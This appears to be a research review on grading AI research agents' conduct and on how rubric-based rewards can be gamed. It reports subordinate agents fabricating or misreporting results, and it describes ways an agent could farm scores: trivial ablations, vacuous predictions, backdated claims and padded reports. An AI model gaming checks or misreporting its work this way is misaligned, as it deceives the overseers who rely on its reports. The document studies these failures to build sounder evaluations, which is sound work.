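Shi and colleagues looked for features of agents' actions that correlated with better task results. Run length was almost uncorrelated with results, with a rank correlation of +0.03 over 85 runs. The strongest correlation, +0.53, was with the number of new ideas an agent first tested in the second half of its run. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more of these ideas than the worst run.

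This research habit has little to do with rigour. An agent could test 20 new ideas late in a run without a control or a second seed for any of them. Shi and colleagues used only executed actions in this analysis, because some logs leave out the agent's reasoning. The +0.53 therefore does not measure whether their Evidence, Experiment or Revision scores go with better results.

New ideas late in a run might help because an agent that keeps refining one idea may soon run out of improvements to find. On Chip-Bench, the hardware-design benchmark, the fourth and later tries of an idea made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain.

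But the correlation is probably inflated. Shi and colleagues report the number of late ideas as the statistic that most strongly separated good runs from bad ones, and the strongest of several noisy statistics tends to look stronger than it is, for the same reason that Run A's best try did. Dividing the number of late ideas by the number of steps lowers the correlation to +0.36. When one model ran the same task twice, the run with more late ideas scored higher in 11 of 16 pairs, but 11 or more would happen by chance about one time in ten.

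### Two papers that experts rejected

Expert reviewers can judge work that has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use, and could rent graphics processors and search the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question.

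One project was to study how language models' personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was to find a way to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did several things that a conduct grader would reward. In the persona project, the agent tested its method against a rival method with the same training budget and dropped its main claim when the result overturned it. In the other project, a replication seemed to reverse the agent's finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subordinate agents made up or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. They found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented experiments to make its paper look better.

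The reviewers' main objections are below, with an assessment of whether a rubric for conduct would catch each one.

| Objection | Would a conduct rubric catch it? |
|---|---|
| The agent seems to have hand-picked the traits it studied | Yes, if it asks how the agent chose its test cases |
| The training data are small, with little justification | Yes |
| A few failed attempts can't show that no method works | Yes, if it compares the claim with the evidence |
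| The validation is insufficient | Yes |
| One measure may be circular | Only if the grader understands the measure |
| The approach has no clear advantage over existing ones | No |
| There is no original positive contribution | No |
| The writing is dense and unclear | No |

A good rubric could therefore catch about half of these faults. The rest concern whether the work was worth doing and whether readers can follow it, which conduct scores aren't meant to measure. A paper can also be rejected even though its findings are true, for example because it reports a dull negative result.

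The third objection exposes a weakness in scores for revision. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small tests. A grader who counts explained rejections might give full marks for this, even though the tests were too weak to justify dropping anything. In the data-shift project, the agent then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could do the job. Suppose that 10% of possible detectors work and an agent tries six at random. The chance that all six fail is

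$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

so six failures would be weak evidence that the other detectors fail too. Graders should apply the same standards of repetition and sample size to a decision to drop an idea as to a claim that it works.

The agents also asked automated reviewers for feedback many times, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A rubric with a few blockers might have helped by showing which faults mattered most.

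Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI agents had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent used a more realistic dataset, but it too ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution.

### Whether the answer depended on the data

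A log can show a sound analysis followed by the right answer even when the analysis had no effect on the answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, from the dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

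Zhang and Li argue that no grader can reliably detect this problem from one run. Suppose two agents produce identical logs and answers on a dataset, but only the first would have changed its answer if the data had pointed to a different one. A grader who has only the original log must give both agents the same score, even though the second agent's answer didn't depend on the data.

Their solution is to run the agent again on altered data. For each question, they made three new versions of the dataset:

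- In one, they shuffled the rows and changed the labels, so the right answer stayed the same.
- In another, they removed the evidence for the right answer.
- In the third, they altered the data to support a different answer.

They checked every alteration with a statistic chosen in advance. To get credit for *evidence-grounded accuracy*, an agent must answer correctly on the original data. It must also change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question when the evidence is missing, and give a different answer when the evidence supports one.

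They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. The results for five models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
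| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The models could answer most of the questions without opening a file. Haiku, the least accurate of the five, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, perhaps because it remembered less biology. Part of its lead also arose because it often changed its answer when the evidence was missing but didn't say that anything was wrong. When Zhang and Li required agents to say so explicitly, every agent's evidence-grounded accuracy fell to between 17% and 28%.

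To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. This suggests that they could analyse the data well enough but often let prior knowledge override it.

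Keeping the original answer when the data contradict it isn't always a mistake. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-established fact might reasonably suspect a mix-up in the lab. But a careful biologist would mention the conflict, which most of the agents that kept the original answer never did. The multiple-choice format also encouraged guessing. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the credit Claude agents got for answers without evidence fell by more than half.

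The argument about identical logs shows that a log can't settle the matter for every conceivable agent, but a log can still provide evidence about real ones. When the data pointed to a different answer, only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the data. A grader could use such statements to choose which answers to check more closely.

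Zhang and Li also had language models judge the logs. When they compared two runs on reversed data, only one of which followed the evidence, the judges scored that run higher only about 12% of the time, counting ties as half. This was largely because the judges had the original answer key. When Zhang and Li told them to grade the use of evidence instead of agreement with the key, the figure rose above 70%. A grader without an answer key, such as the event graph, wouldn't have this particular bias.

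The same test could work for machine-learning experiments. A tester could secretly swap the code behind the two methods in Run B, so that the one labelled "new" was really the old one. An agent that relied on its results should then report that the "new" method did worse. The test would require repeating all the training runs, and the agent might discover the swap by reading the code.

A version that takes less compute would replay the log up to the final results, edit the numbers and let the agent write its report, without retraining any models. This would test only the last step, from results to conclusion, but an agent could ignore an otherwise sound experiment at that step.

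### What clinical trials suggest

For about 30 years, medical researchers have studied how a trial's methods affect its results. Schulz and colleagues published an early study in 1995 on *allocation concealment*, which means the people who enrol patients can't find out which treatment the next patient will get. Without concealment, a doctor might steer sicker patients away from the new treatment and make it look better than it is.

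These studies usually use *meta-analyses*, each of which combines several trials of the same treatment. The researchers compare the trials that used a safeguard with those that didn't. If the trials without it consistently report larger benefits, the lack of the safeguard is probably inflating the results. The researchers don't need to know how well the treatment really works to make this comparison.

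*Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a review of dental research, describes one such study by Wood and colleagues of 804 trials in 102 meta-analyses. Trials without allocation concealment overestimated the benefit by an average of 17% overall, 9% for objective outcomes and 31% for subjective ones. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* also found larger effects in physical-therapy trials with inappropriate concealment. It warns that different sources of bias may interact, and that separating them would take meta-analyses with more trials than most have.

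Savovic, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials*, used reviewers' existing ratings of 2,815 trials in 256 meta-analyses. Trials rated as having a high or unclear risk of bias in how they generated the random order of treatments had odds ratios 9% lower on average than other trials (95% interval 2% to 14%), which here meant larger apparent benefits. If the other trials of a treatment gave an odds ratio of 0.80, trials with this rating would typically give about 0.73.

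This is encouraging for conduct grading because it shows that ratings of single practices can be related to real differences in results. It is also stronger evidence in one respect than the correlations between AI models, because trials in a meta-analysis test the same treatment, and comparing them is like comparing runs on the same question.

But the average differences are modest and wouldn't let a reader tell which individual trials had reached the wrong conclusion. A trial with poor concealment can still be right, and correcting the results of all such trials by 17% would make some estimates worse. Trials with better safeguards may also differ in other ways, such as size or funding.

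The medical evidence is also a reason to be wary of total scores. Jüni and colleagues reported in 1999 that different scales for rating the overall quality of trials could lead to conflicting conclusions. The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose one run has a fair baseline but a single seed, and another has ten seeds but an untuned baseline. A scale that gives a fair baseline three times the weight of multiple seeds would score the runs 0.75 and 0.25. A scale with the opposite weights would reverse the scores. Anyone studying whether good practice predicts true conclusions should therefore test each practice separately before testing a total score.

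The difference between objective and subjective outcomes may have a counterpart in agent research. Safeguards probably matter most where the agent has the most freedom, such as when it chooses its own metric or decides which runs to leave out.

### What a pass mark is worth

Suppose 30% of the claims that agents make are true. This isn't an especially pessimistic assumption, given how few claimed improvements set a new best in the data from Shi and colleagues. A lab sets a pass mark for conduct. Of the true claims, 80% come from runs that pass, which is the mark's *sensitivity*. Of the false claims, 70% come from runs that fail, which is its *specificity*. For 100 claims, the results would be:

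| | Run passes | Run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Claim is false | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The share of passing claims that are true is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3} = \frac{24}{45} \approx 53\%$$

Of the claims that pass, 53% are true, compared with 30% of all claims. The pass mark is therefore useful, but a lab that trusted every passing claim would still be wrong almost half the time. The mark is better at identifying false claims, since only 11% of the claims that fail are true, though a lab that discarded every failing claim would lose six true ones.

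The result depends heavily on how many claims are true to begin with:

| True claims before grading | True claims among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 73% |

A surprising claim that passes is therefore less likely to be true than an ordinary claim that passes, even if the two logs are equally good. Passing claims are also less likely to be true when they come from an agent that tests many unlikely hypotheses.

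If 30% of claims are true, specificity (the share of false claims that fail) would have to rise from 70% to about 96% before 90% of passing claims were true. Grader error makes this harder, because a judge that misses an unfair baseline lets false claims through. Even perfect grading wouldn't be enough if careful runs often reach false conclusions. For example, a bug that favours the new method under every seed would get past most conduct rubrics.

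A better use of the pass mark is to decide which claims to replicate. Suppose the lab reruns each passing comparison with enough new seeds to detect a true gain 80% of the time, and a method with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing better. About 97% of the claims that pass both the grading and the rerun would be true, as long as the false ones were due to chance. The lab would rerun 45 comparisons instead of 100. Rerunning the same code wouldn't catch the bug, so important claims also need a fresh implementation.

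The sensitivity and specificity in this example are invented. Nobody seems to have measured them for any published conduct score by checking whether the conclusions replicated.

### A study that would settle the question

To test whether good process scores go with trustworthy conclusions, researchers would need many runs on questions whose answers they could establish by replication. They could choose 40 pairs of small machine-learning methods and ask agents whether the second method in each pair beats the first. About half the pairs should have a real difference, so that an agent couldn't do well by always reporting an improvement.

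A separate team would settle each answer by tuning both methods equally, writing more than one implementation and training each method under about 100 seeds. If results varied by chance as much as in the running example, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06 points, small enough to detect a gain of 0.2 points. Doing this for 40 pairs would take at least 8,000 training runs, which is feasible only if the models are small.

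Three agents could then attempt each question ten times, giving 1,200 runs. Graders would score the logs without knowing the answers, using a rubric fixed in advance. At the $8 per run estimated earlier for the event graph, grading would cost roughly $10,000, a small part of the total.

The main comparison should pair runs by the same agent on the same question, one that reached the right conclusion and one that reached the wrong one. If the run with the right conclusion has the higher process score in only half of the pairs, the score doesn't help decide which findings to trust. The score should also predict correctness better than simpler clues, such as the agent's stated confidence or the size of the claimed gain compared with the noise.

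The effects may be small, so detecting them could take many runs. Suppose claims from low-scoring runs hold up 50% of the time and claims from high-scoring runs 65%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 170 independent runs in each group. Detecting the correlation of 0.12 that Madiraju and Madiraju found would take about 540 in total. Runs on the same question aren't fully independent, so more would be needed in practice.

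The researchers could also compare the gains reported by runs with and without each practice, as has been done for clinical trials. If runs with untuned baselines reported an average gain of 0.6 points and runs with tuned baselines reported 0.2 on the same questions, the untuned baselines would be inflating the claims. Assigning the practices at random would make the comparison more convincing, since agents that choose to tune their baselines may be better in other ways.

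A study like this would cover only questions with a clear answer. It wouldn't show whether conduct scores are useful for projects like the two that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where the agent also has to decide what is worth testing. For those projects, researchers would have to wait until other teams had tried to build on the findings.

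## What happens when agents are prompted or trained to score well

The agents whose logs Shi and colleagues scored didn't know about the scoring method, so if one repeated a comparison under ten seeds, it wasn't trying to raise its score. But a developer could put the rubric in an agent's instructions or use the score as a training reward. The agent can then raise its score by running better experiments, or by adding whatever the grader counts as a sign of them.

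The second can happen without any intent to deceive. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. In a simplified version of GRPO, a common training method, attempt $i$ gets the credit

$$r_i - \bar r$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average for the group. Suppose eight attempts at Run A's question average 0.50, and one scores 0.60 because it happened to include a pointless ablation. Training then makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the ablation.

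### Adding signs of rigor to Run A

Run A's agent credited its gain to two changes, the filter and the schedule, and ablated neither, so its ablation ratio is 0/2. Suppose it adds three settings that do nothing, such as a cap on update size that no update ever reaches. If it credits all five components and removes the three useless ones one at a time, the ratio rises to 3/5, even though the agent still hasn't tested the filter or the schedule.

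An agent can also raise its score by running more seeds on a question whose answer is already obvious. One run of each would show that a trained model beats an untrained one, but the agent can run ten of each and report the result as a finding. Run A scored 0.18 for repetition on its main claim. If the grader averages over all the claims in the report, one extra claim of this kind raises the score to 0.59, and four raise it to 0.84.

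An agent can raise its score under the event graph by making vague predictions. Before each of its ten tries, the agent in Run A could predict something nearly certain, such as that the model will reach at least 65%. If the judge labels the tries as checks and treats the ten predictions as separate statements, every check settles a statement, and Run A's Experiment score rises from 0.45 to 0.95.

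After all this, Run A still compares the best of ten tries with a single untuned baseline run.

Some criteria are harder to satisfy without doing the work. If the instructions require the same number of tuning trials for both methods, the easiest way to comply is usually to run the trials, and a program can count them. But text alone might satisfy a request for "evidence of careful reasoning." A required step also stops being informative when a grader counts it, as with the belief updates that the protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* makes agents record. When Kuroki and colleagues told models to follow four reasoning steps, prediction scores rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

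### Five ways to farm the event graph

Shi and colleagues designed their method to resist gaming by an agent that knows the rubric. One threat they consider is *timeline forgery*, in which an agent claims afterwards to have expected a surprising result. The method finds the step in the log where each statement first appeared, so it can reject backdated predictions as long as the software around the agent writes the log and the agent can't edit it.

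The other threat is *rubric farming*, which means writing empty text to raise the score. They list five versions:

| What the agent does | Defense |
|---|---|
| States many trivial hypotheses | A hypothesis earns nothing without a linked action, and a belief stated before any result lowers one of the Evidence measures |
| Presents information from a tool's output as a new insight | The method checks when the information first appeared |
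| Cites its own earlier thoughts as evidence | Only links to executed actions count as evidence |
| Admits an error without changing the code | The agent must revise the work it ran |
| Avoids predictions that could fail | Every launched experiment counts in the denominator of one Experiment measure, with or without a prediction |

Several of these seem to have gaps in their published definitions. The penalty for early statements applies to beliefs and conjectures, so an agent might avoid it by phrasing its statements as predictions. An agent also earns Revision credit for stating why a contradicted idea failed. Run B's agent could write that the filter failed because the data were already clean, and earn that credit without checking or changing anything.

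The last defense looks weakest, because an agent can get credit for an experiment without predicting its result. Run A made no predictions and could still score 0.91 for Experiment. An agent that never encounters evidence against its ideas also gets no Revision score, which is better for it than a low one.

These possible exploits come from reading the rules, and an actual agent might find them hard to carry out. Shi and colleagues had not tested their defenses on agents prompted or trained to raise the scores. They call doing so the natural next stress test.

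### What an executed action proves

When graders give credit only for executed actions, an agent can't earn credit for experiments it only describes. If the report mentions ten seeds and the log contains one, the agent gets no credit for the other nine.

The requirement doesn't ensure that an experiment is worth running. An agent could predict that a learning rate of 100 will make training diverge, confirm it in a minute, and get credit for a check that settled a prediction. The event graph gives no credit for a check that repeats an answer already in the log, but that rule doesn't exclude this check, because the agent knew the answer before the log began.

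The difference from a useful test shows up in the expected information. If the agent gives a prediction a probability $p$ of coming true, a test with a clear answer provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.08 bits at 99%. Twelve near-certain experiments together provide slightly less information than one even bet, but a grader who counts settled predictions gives them twelve times the credit.

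Asking the agent for its probabilities wouldn't fix this, since it could write 50% every time. A grader could instead show another model the log from before the experiment and ask it to predict the result. If that model is nearly certain and correct, the experiment deserves little credit, unless it checks that the code works.

### From proof steps to experiments

The idea of rewarding steps comes largely from work on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) found that training on final answers alone gave about as many correct answers as training with feedback on the steps, but that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one model on about 800,000 human labels for single steps and another on final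 answers. When each was used to choose among many solutions to competition problems, the model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other.

A grader can check a proof step from what comes before it. If one line reads $3x = 12$, then $x = 4$ follows, and nothing later in the proof can make that step invalid, though the step might still be useless.

The value of an experimental step can depend on what the agent does later. Running the baseline with ten seeds is useful if the agent then runs the new method under the same conditions, but nearly useless if it changes the dataset. An ablation loses most of its value if the agent abandons the method. A result's meaning can also be unclear at first. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) points out that a failed experiment may refute a hypothesis or reveal a variable the scientist left out, and that the result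 alone doesn't show which.

*SCI-PRM* (2026) applies the approach used for mathematical reasoning to scientific reasoning with tools. It trains a model to score each step from the question and the history so far, using automatic true-or-false labels. Such a model could detect a misread tool output, but it can't determine whether a comparison will become part of a sound study, because the rest of the study hasn't happened yet.

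### Training an agent to replicate papers

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), a judge assigns credit after the run is over. The agent, Faraday, has an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce one figure from a published paper without seeing it. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that delegates much of the coding to a larger model, GPT-5.5.

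The judge, also built on GPT-5.5, can read the log, run the code and see the original figure. It scores five things from 0 to 1, and the reward is their average:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the replication supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its compute budget
- whether it followed its instructions and avoided cheating

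The reward therefore mixes conduct with outcome. Another model writes a separate rubric for each task, and the agent never sees it.

The judge also gives each turn a weight $u_k$. If turn $k$ contains $n_k$ tokens, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

so they move credit between turns without adding any overall. With two turns of equal length and weights of 1.5 and 0.5, a run credit of 0.2 becomes 0.3 for the first turn and 0.1 for the second. When the team removed the weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 further steps.

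Training this way takes a lot of judging. One late training step used 80 runs with three judge sessions each, for a total of up to 40 hours of judge time. Grading the same step with the event graph would take about 52,000 judge calls.

By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. Its lead came from deeper experiments, better-supported claims and better-looking figures. It only matched Claude on integrity and faithful implementation. The same judge supplied the training reward, so these scores don't show whether Faraday would also have improved on an independent measure.

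Falck and colleagues ran two blind studies with human experts. In the first, 19 experts ranked runs on ten tasks where the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler judge. They agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which could be chance ($p = 0.109$). The rubric judge's rank correlation with the experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between experts and 0.66 between two readings by the judge. The judge's readings therefore matched each other much better than they matched the experts' rankings, at least on these deliberately difficult cases.

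In the second study, 11 experts compared Faraday with Claude and GPT-5.5 on runs where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both. They ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons (71%), against the third expected by chance. This supports the judge's verdict when the lead is large but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday on average.

Some individual runs do show better conduct. In a task on predicting atomic forces, Faraday trained five times at each dataset size and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 run used one seed. In another task, Faraday's coding assistant tried to build a network by hand when training failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. These examples may not be typical, because the team chose them from the runs with the largest leads.

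Prompting achieved much less. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions after reading its runs and the judge's feedback. The final prompt correctly described the faults in earlier runs but brought no meaningful improvement. At least in this case, telling the agent what the judge disliked wasn't enough to raise its score, either honestly or by farming.

### Rewards for plans and research reports

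Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. They extracted a goal and ten rubric items from each of thousands of papers. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals.

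Here an independent measure did improve, though the model never ran an experiment. Plans also grew much longer in early trials, because longer plans cover more items and judges tend to favor length. The team had to limit how long the plans could be.

Other projects reward agents that search the literature and write reports. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on rubrics also improved on expert reasoning benchmarks. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how agents conduct experiments. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds a reward for sufficient use of search tools, which an agent could presumably earn with searches it doesn't need.

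### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the clearest failure, in which a small model was trained to answer health questions with a reward that added up points from a checklist. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria kept out of training. The trained model wrote four times as much and sometimes buried urgent advice, such as calling an ambulance, thousands of characters into the answer. In creative writing, however, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model.

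The cause seems to be largely that the scores for separate criteria are added together. Suppose a conduct rubric gives equal weight to fair tuning and to including ablations, and an agent tunes fairly in 10% of its runs. If it starts adding trivial ablations to every run, its average score rises by 0.5 when the criteria are summed. If both criteria must hold before either counts, the score rises by only 0.1, and the agent has much more to gain from tuning fairly. Grouping the medical criteria in a similar way, and adding conditions that void a group, raised the held-out score from 26.0 to 36.8, which was still far below the untrained model's score.

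Strict grouping can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because GRPO needs the attempts in a group to have different scores. If 10% of attempts tune fairly, a group of eight will contain none of them 43% of the time. Lenient judging causes the same problem when every attempt gets full marks. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses got full marks for 41.2% of prompts at one stage of training. The judge was giving high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct.

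A more accurate judge won't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a medical model trained with a strong judge. The judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric was incomplete. Leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

Developers can look for such problems before training. The medical study edited 300 answers and measured the change in reward. Naming a medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Developers could test a conduct rubric the same way by adding a trivial ablation to Run B's log, then deleting the baseline's tuning, and comparing how much each edit changes the score.

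### Whether to train on conduct

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that reasoning itself must become a training target, since better scaffolds helped little in their tests. There is a good case for this, because training on outcomes also shapes conduct and would reward Run A's agent for picking its luckiest try. Training agents to imitate published papers isn't enough either, because papers usually leave out failed attempts.

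*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the right reward changes as results come in. A system rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard a material if the two disagree, even though the disagreement could help improve the simulation. A fixed rubric for grading conduct could similarly reward an agent for running ten seeds even after the first had revealed a bug.

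The other objection is that a score loses its value as a check once agents train on it. Take the earlier pass mark, with 30 true claims out of 100, and suppose that training makes every run pass:

| | Claims that pass | True claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 24 |
| After training, if agents learn only the signs | 100 | 30 |
| After training, if conduct really improves | 100 | 50 |

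In the last row, training has worked, since half of all claims are now true. But the pass mark no longer separates true claims from false ones, and a lab can't tell from the scores alone which of the last two rows it is in. So both arguments can be right. Training on conduct seems worth trying if the lab has another way to check the result.

### Keeping some criteria out of training

When a rubric is hidden from the agent, as in Falck and colleagues' work, training still favors whatever satisfies its criteria, because the reward depends on them. A criterion is held out of training only if it has no effect on the reward.

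For experiments, the reward could cover practices that a program can count, such as equal numbers of tuning trials and seeds. The held-out checks could include reruns under fresh seeds and tests that alter the results to see whether the agent's conclusion changes. These checks take too much compute to apply to every training run, but a lab could apply them to a sample. If the trained score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the share of claims that replicate stays at 30%, the agent has probably learned only to show the signs of good practice.

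Adding a second judge also helps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another model family. If the first score rises while the second falls, the agent is learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers. A second judge using the same rubric would still miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so it can't replace held-out criteria.

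Holding a check out of the reward has a drawback, since the reward does nothing directly to correct a fault it doesn't cover. Held-out scores also become less reliable once a lab uses them to choose between agents. If a lab saves ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best held-out score, luck inflates that score just as it inflated Run A's best try. The lab would need fresh tasks to find out how good the chosen version is.
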